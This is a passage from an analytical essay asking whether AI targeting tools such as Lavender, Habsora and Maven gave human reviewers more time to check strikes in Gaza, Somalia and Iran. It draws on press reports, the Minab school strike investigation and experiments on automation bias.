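The strongest evidence of very short reviews concerns people whom Lavender marked as junior militants. According to +972's sources, an officer in earlier wars who proposed killing someone at home had to complete a long procedure the army called "incrimination". It involved cross-checking evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, finding his address and contact details, and establishing when he was at home. Staff could do this by hand because the list held only a few dozen names.

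About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred of the people Lavender had selected and found that about 90 percent belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the rest of its selections without examining the intelligence behind them. One senior officer, whom the Lavender report calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target, checked only that the person was a man, and reviewed dozens a day. The army assumed that Lavender had made a mistake if it marked a woman.

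That check could not detect when the software had marked a man in error. The sources' examples included police officers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that a militant had once owned.

B.'s figures also suggest that he had time for longer checks. Sixty checks at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, and in a ten-hour shift he could have spent ten minutes on each target. He may have had other duties, but by his account the army had decided that longer checks were unnecessary. He called himself "a stamp of approval" and said the procedure saved a lot of time.

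The review continued after the 20 seconds. B. said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage, and other sources said that the army already held files on most potential targets in Gaza, with an expected number of civilian deaths for each. But these later steps considered the risk to other people, and on this account nobody rechecked whether the man himself was a militant.

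The Washington Post's sources gave a wider range, saying that vetting a suggestion from Habsora or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Three minutes is nine times as long as B.'s check, and five hours would allow a thorough examination. If nine files in ten took three minutes and the tenth took five hours, the average would be about 33 minutes, even though most targets got only three. Outsiders cannot tell which figure was typical without knowing how many files fell at each end of the range.

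The two accounts could both be true, because the Washington Post's range covers buildings as well as people, while B. described one check on one kind of suspect. One of the Post's sources also said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This seems to support +972's account, but the support may not be independent, because both outlets withheld their sources' names and the same person could have spoken to both.

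The IDF rejects the +972 account. It told the Guardian that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, but B. was describing what officers did. A log of how long analysts kept files open would be a stronger answer to that account.

### Checking the tool instead of the target

Sampling is a normal way to test a process that makes thousands of decisions. B. said he trusted the statistics more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is a serious argument because people review targets badly when they are angry or grieving.

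A sample can be used to estimate how often the software is wrong, but finding the errors requires checking each name. If 10 percent of 37,000 names were errors, Lavender marked 3,700 people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing. The 90 percent figure also applies only to the cut-off score in use when staff drew the sample. B. said that the army attacked people with lower scores on days without enough targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative at times brought in police and civil defence workers. Both changes would add weaker cases, which need more review.

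Outsiders do not know what cut-off the army used. A former British army officer with Israeli military connections told The National (*Data-driven deaths*, 2025) that target officers were apparently content with a probability of 80 percent. It has not been established that this figure is right or that the score is a probability, but if both are true, as many as one in five people at the cut-off would be wrongly identified.

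One intelligence source defended the short checks with an argument close to the claim, saying that it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant. But B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war and did not know who they were. On these accounts, the army gave the shortest checks to the people it knew least about, because it placed less value on killing them.

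### The lawyers' share

No source gives the number of files that an Israeli legal adviser handled per day before or after these tools were introduced. Noah Sylvia, a research analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, stated in the RUSI commentary *Israel's Targeting AI* that IDF lawyers must sign off on every target, even if there are hundreds in a day. But in a later RUSI commentary, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Sylvia thought it unlikely, given the number of airstrikes, that a lawyer had rigorously examined each of them.

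Both statements could be correct, since every file could have been signed even if most were read only cursorily. However, the doubt in the second statement is inferred from the number of strikes, and it depends on how many lawyers the IDF had. The IDF would have needed 43 lawyers working ten hours a day on nothing else to spend an hour on each of 429 daily strikes, or 11 to spend 15 minutes on each.

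Fixed limits on civilian deaths would also have reduced the lawyers' work. A source told +972 that under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", staff could strike every target with five or fewer predicted civilian deaths. Approving a target under such a limit requires only a quick check of one number. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that a strike on a home with the same estimate would not always have been approved then. The IDF denies assessing strikes by category. This is perhaps the sharpest conflict between the two accounts, because a standing limit seems to leave little room for individual judgement.

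The casualty estimate sometimes came from a quick calculation. A soldier told the Washington Post that his unit had to estimate casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower to estimate how many people were still in the district, then divided by the number who normally lived there. If the result for a building was 25 percent or less, a green light appeared and the file could go to a commander.

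Suppose that 2,000 of a district's 10,000 residents have stayed. The formula applies that 20 percent to each building, so it estimates that a building that normally houses 40 people holds eight. If neighbours have gathered in the basement, it may hold 100. The soldier said that without the software the army might have telephoned people to see whether they were home. That would have been slower but more accurate, so in this case automation replaced a better check instead of making time for one.

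### Accuracy or volume

Sylvia's second commentary contains the most developed argument that the IDF used the gains from its AI tools to increase the number of targets. Sylvia does not think the tools are harmful in themselves. Software can sort more data than analysts can read, which could make identifications more certain if staff corroborate them with another kind of intelligence and set a high confidence threshold. Planning software could quickly show how each choice of bomb and location would affect civilians, and lead a commander to change or cancel a strike. Israel was well placed to benefit because it had watched Gaza closely for years.

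Sylvia concludes that in practice the IDF used AI "not to refine targeting, but to expand and expedite its target cycle." Sylvia cites the number of targets struck, reports of checks lasting under a minute, and the lack of any sign that the army fed the results of its strikes back into its models.

This argument relies heavily on +972, and Sylvia acknowledges that nobody can fully verify +972's claims without access to the IDF's systems. The argument therefore adds little independent evidence about review time. The IDF disputes the conclusion. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reports that the IDF told AP its tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy". Even if that is true, the IDF concedes that the number of targets has increased and does not claim that reviews take longer.

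The history of Unit 8200 gives Sylvia's argument some support apart from +972's sources on the war. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in 2021, had called people a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, in a book he wrote under a pen name. A commander who sees approval as a bottleneck is unlikely to use saved hours to lengthen it. People familiar with the unit told the Washington Post that it cut Arabic specialists, and that by October 2023 engineers and other technical workers made up 60 percent of its employees, twice the share of a decade earlier.

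Arabic speakers are among those best able to catch some of the software's errors. An intelligence officer told AP that he had seen targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation from Arabic, and that the system had wrongly flagged a list of high school students as potential militants. The IDF says that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated conversation used to identify a target. That rule would be harder to follow with fewer Arabic specialists and more intercepts.

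### Explanations other than the software

Checks might have become shorter in this war even without AI. According to +972's sources, the IDF decided after 7 October that it could target every member of Hamas's military wing at home, which it had previously done only with senior commanders. The list grew from dozens of people to tens of thousands, and the army turned to Lavender because its staff could not investigate them all one by one. On this account, the shortage of review time came from the policy and preceded the use of the software.

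Looser limits on civilian harm similarly reduced the number of files staff had to discuss, regardless of how they had estimated that harm. Common Dreams, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that officers could at first risk up to 20 civilian lives in each airstrike. Mimran told the Washington Post that in 2014 the accepted figure was one civilian for a high-level militant.

Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If one person had spent just one day reviewing each member, a staff of 300 would have needed 100 days. To keep the old incrimination procedure, the army would have had to attack far fewer people or take much longer.

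Commanders also pressed for speed. B. recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." The targeting directorate source who said that staff were judged by the number of targets they generated told +972 that they worked from a checklist and had no time to look into a target in depth. Two days after the attack, the IDF's spokesperson said publicly that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy," a priority that can be explained without AI.

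The 2021 war is the closest thing to a test of whether Habsora alone increases the pace of strikes. The IDF had the software then, but its aims were more limited and, according to +972's sources, its protocols still required high-rise buildings to be empty before an attack. The pace of strikes stayed within the range of earlier wars. This suggests that the software did not increase the pace by itself, although an 11-day war with a new tool is a weak comparison.

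Policy and software probably worked together. The decision to attack junior militants in their homes required either a vast number of reviewers or a way to manage without them, which Lavender provided. It is less clear whether Lavender lowered scrutiny compared with the same war fought without it. Without Lavender, the army might have left most of the junior suspects alone, in which case the tool led to thousands of poorly checked strikes. Or the army might have bombed on even weaker information. Shereshevsky's doubt about what forces would do without such software is especially relevant here.

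The available evidence indicates that the third step of the claim failed for at least some targets in the opening weeks, because the army used the time it saved to attack more people. Official strike counts establish the volume of attacks, but the evidence that checks became shorter comes almost entirely from anonymous soldiers and is strongest for junior suspects. It does not show how long staff spent checking a rocket launcher or a senior commander, or whether practice improved later in the war.

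### Records that would settle it

IDF records could resolve most of these questions. Dated versions of the Intelligence Directorate's procedures, along with any wartime orders, would show whether the army cut the number of required sources from two to one and let officers adopt Lavender's list without further checks. If the software logs who opens a file and when, those logs would show how long analysts, approving officers and lawyers spent on each one. Duty rosters would show how many legal advisers worked each shift, and approval records would show how many suggestions each reviewer rejected.

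An investigator would need the same records for 2014 and 2021, with buildings, senior commanders and junior suspects counted separately. If the logs from October and November 2023 showed that analysts spent an hour on a typical Lavender file and rejected one in ten, B.'s 20-second reviews would look like the practice of a single unit. The IDF could not credibly say that its analysts had examined each target independently if the logs showed thousands of approvals that each took under a minute.

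According to Sylvia's summary of the +972 report, the army stopped carrying out damage assessments after strikes on junior militants. If so, it may never have recorded whether it killed the right person in strikes on the targets that received the shortest checks, which could make errors the reviews missed harder to find.

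## United States strikes in Somalia and Iran

American forces began using Maven's algorithms in 2017, four years before the IDF first used Habsora. The United States had already been attacking the armed group al-Shabaab in Somalia for years, so outsiders can compare strikes there before and after the software arrived. The 2026 war with Iran has produced different evidence, namely a US military investigation of one disastrous strike and officials' accounts of how the target got through review.

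### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle Airbase, which US special forces were using, that month. The Intercept published the comparison with Airwars, a British group that records reports of civilian harm. The figures below come from a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for those in the last row, which are deaths divided by strikes.

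| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the extra deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 79 deaths. But the rate is more relevant than the total to how closely each target was reviewed. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, whereas they should have fallen if reviewers had used time saved by Maven to check each strike more closely and nothing else had changed.

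The shares in the third row imply roughly 9 harmful strikes before Maven and 31 after. These strikes caused an average of about 2.7 deaths each before and 2.6 after, so harmful strikes became more common but not deadlier. This could be because more mistaken targets got past review, or because forces started attacking in more populated places.

These numbers are small. If the risk of harming civilians had been the same in both periods, a gap at least this wide would still appear by chance in about one in four comparisons.

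Civilian deaths are also an indirect measure of scrutiny, because they can rise when a force moves into towns or fall when it switches to smaller bombs, regardless of how carefully it reviews each strike. The comparison includes no direct evidence, such as the hours reviewers spent on each strike.

### The rules changed in the same year

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors.

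Each of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, the deaths per strike, or both, even without software. A reviewer who no longer needs near certainty can finish a review sooner, and approval at a lower level may remove a reviewer altogether. Scrutiny per target therefore probably fell in Somalia after 2017, but the new rules are enough to explain the drop.

Shabibi names these other factors and says it is nearly impossible to establish what AI contributed, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. In the Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi adds that the number of American strikes Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria is still classified.

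It is also unclear how much the software did in Somalia at first, because special operators there disconnected the early algorithms after finding them useless. Manson puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent, although Bot Mutiny notes that these figures are not specific to Somalia. If operators kept the software off for part of 2018, some of the strikes "after Maven" took place without it.

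Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and that seems right. A company spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted reply contains no figures. The Somalia record counts against one strong version of the claim about closer review, because any improvement Maven made to reviewers' work was not enough to outweigh the looser rules.

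### Who counts the dead

Changes in how strikes were recorded may also explain part of the increase. According to an archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. Better recording in the later period would raise the recorded harm even if actual harm had not increased.

The same page estimates that declared or likely American actions killed 91 to 167 civilians in Somalia over almost 19 years. The minimum counts in Shabibi's comparison add up to 104 for four years, more than the lower estimate for the whole campaign. This is most likely because the comparison includes alleged strikes with weaker evidence of American responsibility.

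An analysis on the Somali news site Hiiraan Online warns that broad criteria for identifying American strikes can attribute someone else's strike to the United States, and that careless use of the data can lead to wrong conclusions about whether the campaign is growing. Broad criteria also help to catch covert American strikes, which matters because the United States has a history of passing its own strikes off as those of others.

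The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command, which runs the strikes, had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of attacks, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Airwars estimated that the toll could be up to 6,800 percent higher, or about 138 deaths. The command has published even less since 2025. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that it no longer shares casualty estimates or assessments of possible civilian harm. Nobody can therefore use its announcements to check whether the latest software has changed the toll.

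### A vehicle in Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, as Shabibi recounts from Manson's book.

The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

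Here the software gave the commander a target he would not otherwise have had. Detecting a vehicle does not show who is inside it, so the useful check would have been to keep watching the car. Shabibi does not report how long anyone did. A commander in the middle of a raid also has reason to fear a vehicle that nobody noticed earlier, and if this one had carried fighters, detecting it might have saved American lives. The case matters to the claim about closer review because finding more targets in a short operation leaves less time to examine each one, unless the commander decides to wait.

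### When strikes fell

American strikes in Somalia later fell by 77 percent, from 219 in Trump's first term to 51 in the four years under President Biden, according to The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia*. So Maven's arrival did not make a continual rise in American strikes inevitable.

That supports the claim less than it may seem to. Fewer strikes leave more reviewer time for each, other things being equal, but The Nation does not discuss review or Maven. It is also uncertain how much the forces in Somalia relied on the software during those years.

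The number of strikes rose again in Trump's second term, to at least 190 in less than a year and a half. DeCamp reports that Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in 2026 by 3 December. Three large swings under three administrations are easier to explain by what each president wanted than by the software. An investigation of 884 American and coalition air operations in four countries supports an explanation based on policy. According to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, the investigators linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept. They used Airwars's data, so their findings do not independently confirm its counts.

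### Targets and strikes in Iran

The war with Iran was much larger. According to Democracy Now!, the Trump administration said that American forces had struck 11,000 targets by 31 March, the 32nd day of the war. That is an average of 344 a day. American forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, so the average after that was about 320 a day. This is consistent with an estimate that Newsmax attributes to CSIS of 300 to 500 a day for the later period, but CSIS may have used the same official statements.

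These are counts of targets, not strikes. A target is a thing or person that a force has decided to attack, such as a building or a launcher, and a strike is an attack. If one aircraft destroys four launchers parked together, that is four targets but what many people would call one strike. A bunker bombed on three different days is one target and three strikes.

Commentators confuse counts of strikes with counts of targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a July 2026 commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, states that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American "strikes" in Iran. That figure is close to the 13,000 targets that the White House reported for the first 38 days, so it is probably a later count of targets rather than strikes.

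The difference affects any estimate of legal review. Four launchers in one park may share a file, in which case a lawyer examines one case and the official count records four. A second attack on the same target a week later needs a new check for civilians but may not raise the count. The Somalia figures count strikes, so comparing them with the Iranian figures cannot show in which campaign targets received more attention.

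Little is public about legal review at this pace, and none of these accounts reports how many lawyers were involved or how long they spent on each target. If every target received an hour of legal review, reviewing 300 to 500 a day would take 30 to 50 lawyers working ten hours each. At fifteen minutes per target, 8 to 13 lawyers would be enough. Lawyers could also have reviewed many fixed sites before the war started, which would make the daily figures less alarming.

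Lyngaas reports that Kurilla, the former head of Central Command, said it had built a system able to attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, with the capacity to do more. The pace of strikes after the opening day therefore used at most about half of that capacity. American forces may have had hours to spare for review, or they may have been short of aircraft, bombs or worthwhile targets.

### The official answer

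In response to concerns about AI in the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official told CNN that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. A 2023 directive, still in force, requires systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation.

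All of this could be true even if the review were very short. The officer who told Manson about clicking "accept" again and again was still a human making decisions. According to GZERO Media, he was an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. This is one person's account, and GZERO Media does not place it in the Iran war. More broadly, Manson thinks the process behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

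Two former military lawyers raised concerns with Lyngaas. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compared the Pentagon's approach to sprinting with scissors. He said commanders or their advisers have to know where a piece of intelligence comes from, whether or not AI has curated it. Checking this takes reviewers time. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, expects the need for legal experts to grow at every stage, from buying a weapon to firing it. If Simpson is right, a force that adopts these tools needs more legal capacity, even if the tools make each lawyer faster.

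On 16 September 2026, Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), on what military AI means for human rights. Witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their argument addresses the weak point in the Pentagon's answer, but it concerns what approval can achieve and does not show how carefully anyone approved targets in Iran.

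### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children died.

The fullest account of what went wrong is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources are officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously and were limited in what they could share. They described a series of smaller failures that added up, rather than a single catastrophic decision.

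The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main American intelligence database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by about 2017. An image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch, painted walls and play markings on the ground.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded remarks about them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the database that informs targeting. Staff later entered the site into Maven with its old classification, alongside other possible targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

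The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and the officials said that the order to hit so many targets at once left less time to finalise them. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of this work in several minutes. This is good evidence that the software saves time, but nothing in the officials' account suggests that staff used the saved hours to recheck old entries.

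An hour of rechecking might well have caught the mistake in this case, because the playground was visible from above. That judgement is easier to make now than in February, when the school was one entry among a thousand. But finding the mistake did not require a week of surveillance or new technology, since someone had already found it seven years earlier.

### What investigators have established

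Investigators have not publicly established that AI caused the strike. The officials named over-reliance on AI as one contributing factor, along with outdated intelligence, a compressed schedule and cuts to civilian-protection staff. It is unclear why some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

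Both accounts can be correct, because software can work as its maker intended while its users rely on it for a check it does not perform. The false description of the site was years old, so it did not originate with Maven. The reported failure was that people assumed the software had checked it.

The evidence of a failure to verify the target is stronger, because outsiders can examine the satellite images. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not taken every practicable step to check what the building was before attacking it, the Los Angeles Times reports. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another in Lamerd the same day, which killed 22 people, were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report is not binding, and no court has ruled on the matter.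 The Pentagon declined to comment.

The Pentagon has not published its findings on the school strike in Iran. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, but in October senior Pentagon figures planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completion.

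Lawmakers have asked about AI more directly. Briseño (2026), in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*, reported that Democrats wrote to defence officials in September that the department had put adoption ahead of governance, which may have led to faulty operations. Two House Democrats later cited the school as an example of AI misuse in a letter to Trump, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. But they made their central point conditional, writing that if the military had killed the children on a chatbot's faulty advice, the public had a right to know. No one has published a finding that a chatbot gave such advice. In November Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still setting out what legislators should ask the department about AI targeting and its protections for civilians.

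Even a full report might not settle how AI affected review more generally. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the department, when pressed about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had been involved. Without knowing which strikes used the software, a military cannot compare how long staff spent checking targets with and without it.

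### Fewer people to check for civilians

After the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Biden administration built up staff at the Pentagon and in its commands to reduce civilian harm. They mapped where civilians lived and worked around a target, assessed who was likely to be there, and developed ways to strike with less risk to civilians. Their review was never mandatory, but it had become routine by the time Hegseth dismantled most of their units.

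People with direct knowledge of the cuts said the combined headcount of several of these teams fell by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations, so a larger team might also have been kept from reviewing the target list.

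A rough calculation shows the effect of the cuts on a campaign of this size. Suppose the team had two weeks before the war to examine 1,000 targets, working ten hours every day. Ten people would have had 84 minutes for each target, and one person about eight. In practice a team would concentrate on the riskiest sites, and the officials were unsure whether the team's usual checks would have raised questions about the school. Mapping the site's civilian surroundings seems more likely than most methods to have revealed the mistake, because the site had a playground on it.

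This is the clearest evidence on the second step of the claim, that the people who review targets get the time saved. American forces could find and process more targets than before, while the Pentagon cut the staff assigned to look for civilians near them. The defence secretary decided on those cuts, and the software did not make them necessary.

The accounts of the Iran war do not show whether lawyers examined the Minab file, or whether their number rose with the number of targets. They also do not show whether legal staff shrank, as the civilian-harm teams did, or grew to make up for the reduction in those teams.

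Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has since told Congress that the command is improving its work on civilian harm. In October the command hosted a symposium on the subject with technical experts and foreign allies, but the announcements do not mention any new reviewers.

### A tool that rechecks the file

The best American example of software leading to closer checks came after the school strike, when Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

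If that is accurate, it is a real gain for scrutiny, because a program can reopen thousands of old files every night, which people rarely have time to do. It could also help with the failure in Minab, if it is given access to records such as the analyst's remarks from 2019. A search of the main database alone would have found only the old description of a Revolutionary Guard facility.

The evidence so far is one anonymous remark, with no figures for how many files the program flagged, how many of those were false alarms, or how many targets commanders dropped as a result. The Pentagon could test the program on the February 2026 target list to see whether it flags the school and how many other sites it flags.

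## Whether reviewers judge better with AI-prepared material and more time

Suppose a headquarters has met the first three conditions: its software saves time, the reviewers get that time, and the commander does not use it for more strikes. A lawyer who used to have one hour for the warehouse file now has two. The claim holds only if the second hour also leads to a better decision, such as rejecting a bad target, asking for a smaller bomb, or approving a good target for sounder reasons.

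According to Perry World House's essay *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, AI "in a perfect world" lets people spend more of their time on higher-level choices, such as ensuring that they comply with the law of war, while the system handles the technical details. Whether that happens depends partly on what is in the target file and partly on how people treat a machine's advice.

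### Mistakes that a longer reading won't reveal

Suppose the headquarters holds forty reports and images about the warehouse. The fusion tool ranks them by how closely they resemble past evidence of rocket storage and puts the top ten in the file. The other thirty include pictures of flour deliveries every morning, because the building is a bakery. A lawyer can spend two days instead of two hours on the ten items and only become more certain that the building holds rockets. Extra time helps if the lawyer uses it to search the other thirty items or to have an analyst look for signs of ordinary use.

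Human analysts also select evidence, and they can be just as one-sided. But a lawyer can ask an analyst what evidence they left out, and the analyst may remember it. With software, the lawyer needs access to the items the tool ranked low and some reason to open them.

A second kind of mistake arises when several sources share one origin. How much this matters is easiest to see with numbers, all of them invented. Suppose that one in five warehouses in the area holds rockets, so the odds are 1 to 4. Suppose also that a source is four times as likely to report rockets when they are there as when they aren't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by four:

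odds after n independent reports = (1 ÷ 4) × 4ⁿ

One report brings the probability to 50 percent, two independent reports bring it to 80 percent, and three bring it to 94 percent. If all three repeat what one informant said, the probability is still 50 percent, but a reviewer who counts them as three separate sources will put it at 94 percent.

Reading three reports more slowly won't show a reviewer that they all rest on one source, unless they share an odd phrase or the same error. The reviewer has to find out where each report came from, which might take a single phone call if the file records the origins and might be impossible if it doesn't. Software can unintentionally make the problem worse. If a language model summarises an intercepted call and a second program uses the summary to raise a building's score, the file may show the call, the summary and the score as three separate items,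 though all of them rest on the call.

The third difficulty is that a program may not give reasons for its suggestion. If it gives a man a score of 85 without an explanation, a reviewer with a free hour doesn't know what to check. If it also shows that the score is based mainly on a phone that once belonged to a militant, the reviewer can ask who carries the phone now. An explanation therefore helps the reviewer use the extra time well, provided that it gives the real basis for the score.

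### Why many scholars expect reviewers to defer

A complete and well-sourced file does not improve legal review if the reviewer accepts the machine's conclusion without testing it. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort human oversight of targeting. Amoroso and colleagues similarly expect time pressure, mental limits and opaque software to combine to displace human judgement. The claim about closer review assumes that the time pressure has gone, but mental limits and opaque software would remain.

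Psychologists distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, for example by approving a strike on a bakery because the system labels it a rocket store. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, for example by not looking for a clinic because a search of the no-strike list found nothing.

People may defer to the machine because thinking is tiring and it offers a ready answer. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes another reason, moral buffering. A person who acts on a machine's advice can share the blame with it if the outcome is terrible, so deferring protects them from guilt, however much time they have for the review.

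Good software can also make reviewers less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a tool gets 100 files wrong in every 1,000 and reviewers catch half, so 50 bad files get through. A better tool gets only 20 wrong, but its users have relaxed and catch only 4, so 16 get through. Fewer bad files reach the commander, but each file gets less scrutiny. That would support using accurate software but count against the claim that it allows closer review.

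Shereshevsky objects that legal and ethical writers often assume such deference without evidence from targeting. They also tend to overlook the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) asked why people choose a human forecaster over an algorithm that does better. Aversion can also be deadly, as in 1988, when the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

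### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa, found aversion among military personnel. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published it online in July 2026. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real military decision-support system and used the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

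Participants considered simulated strikes based on intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the team's two competing initial expectations. People might defer to AI because it seems objective, or they might prefer human assessments because they worry about AI's limits and who is responsible for its mistakes.

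The participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage. This difference disappeared when they were given more detailed information about the basis of the recommendation. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In summarizing the study, Shereshevsky gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

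According to a reader's comment beneath Schneier's post, participants in the paper's second experiment saw three points of source data for each strike, and men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If this is correct, the result for vengefulness is relevant to the argument of the Israeli officer who trusted Lavender's statistics more than a grieving soldier, because it means that feelings affect approvals even when people are reviewing a machine's suggestions.

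This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's suggestions to a person's, but weaker evidence that they review the machine's suggestions carefully. A participant who trusted human analysts too much and AI slightly less would appear averse to AI, even if they had questioned neither. Approval rates also don't show whether participants looked for contrary evidence.

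Approval rates also can't show which decisions were better. If the AI's suggestions were as sound as the human ones, reviewers were wrong to be more reluctant to approve them. The effect of detail is also unclear. According to the abstract, explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluation, which would support the claim. But detail that closes the gap in approval rates also makes people more willing to act on the AI's advice, which is harmful whenever the advice is wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations in other fields have reduced over-reliance in some studies and increased it in others.

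The stronger aversion at high collateral damage is reassuring for strikes whose danger appears in the file. It protects less when the estimate is wrongly low, as in the example of the families asleep in the school, because the reviewer then sees nothing on the screen to be wary of.

### Why aversion and quick approvals can coexist

The experiment seems hard to reconcile with the testimony about 20-second approvals in Gaza. One reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the officers in Gaza were following a policy.

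+972 Magazine's sources said that officers had permission to adopt Lavender's selections without examining them. An officer with that permission may distrust the software and still approve its suggestion in seconds. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if the people who write standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault is theirs, and the operator need not be biased. They also think that the early reports of seconds-long checks were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted.

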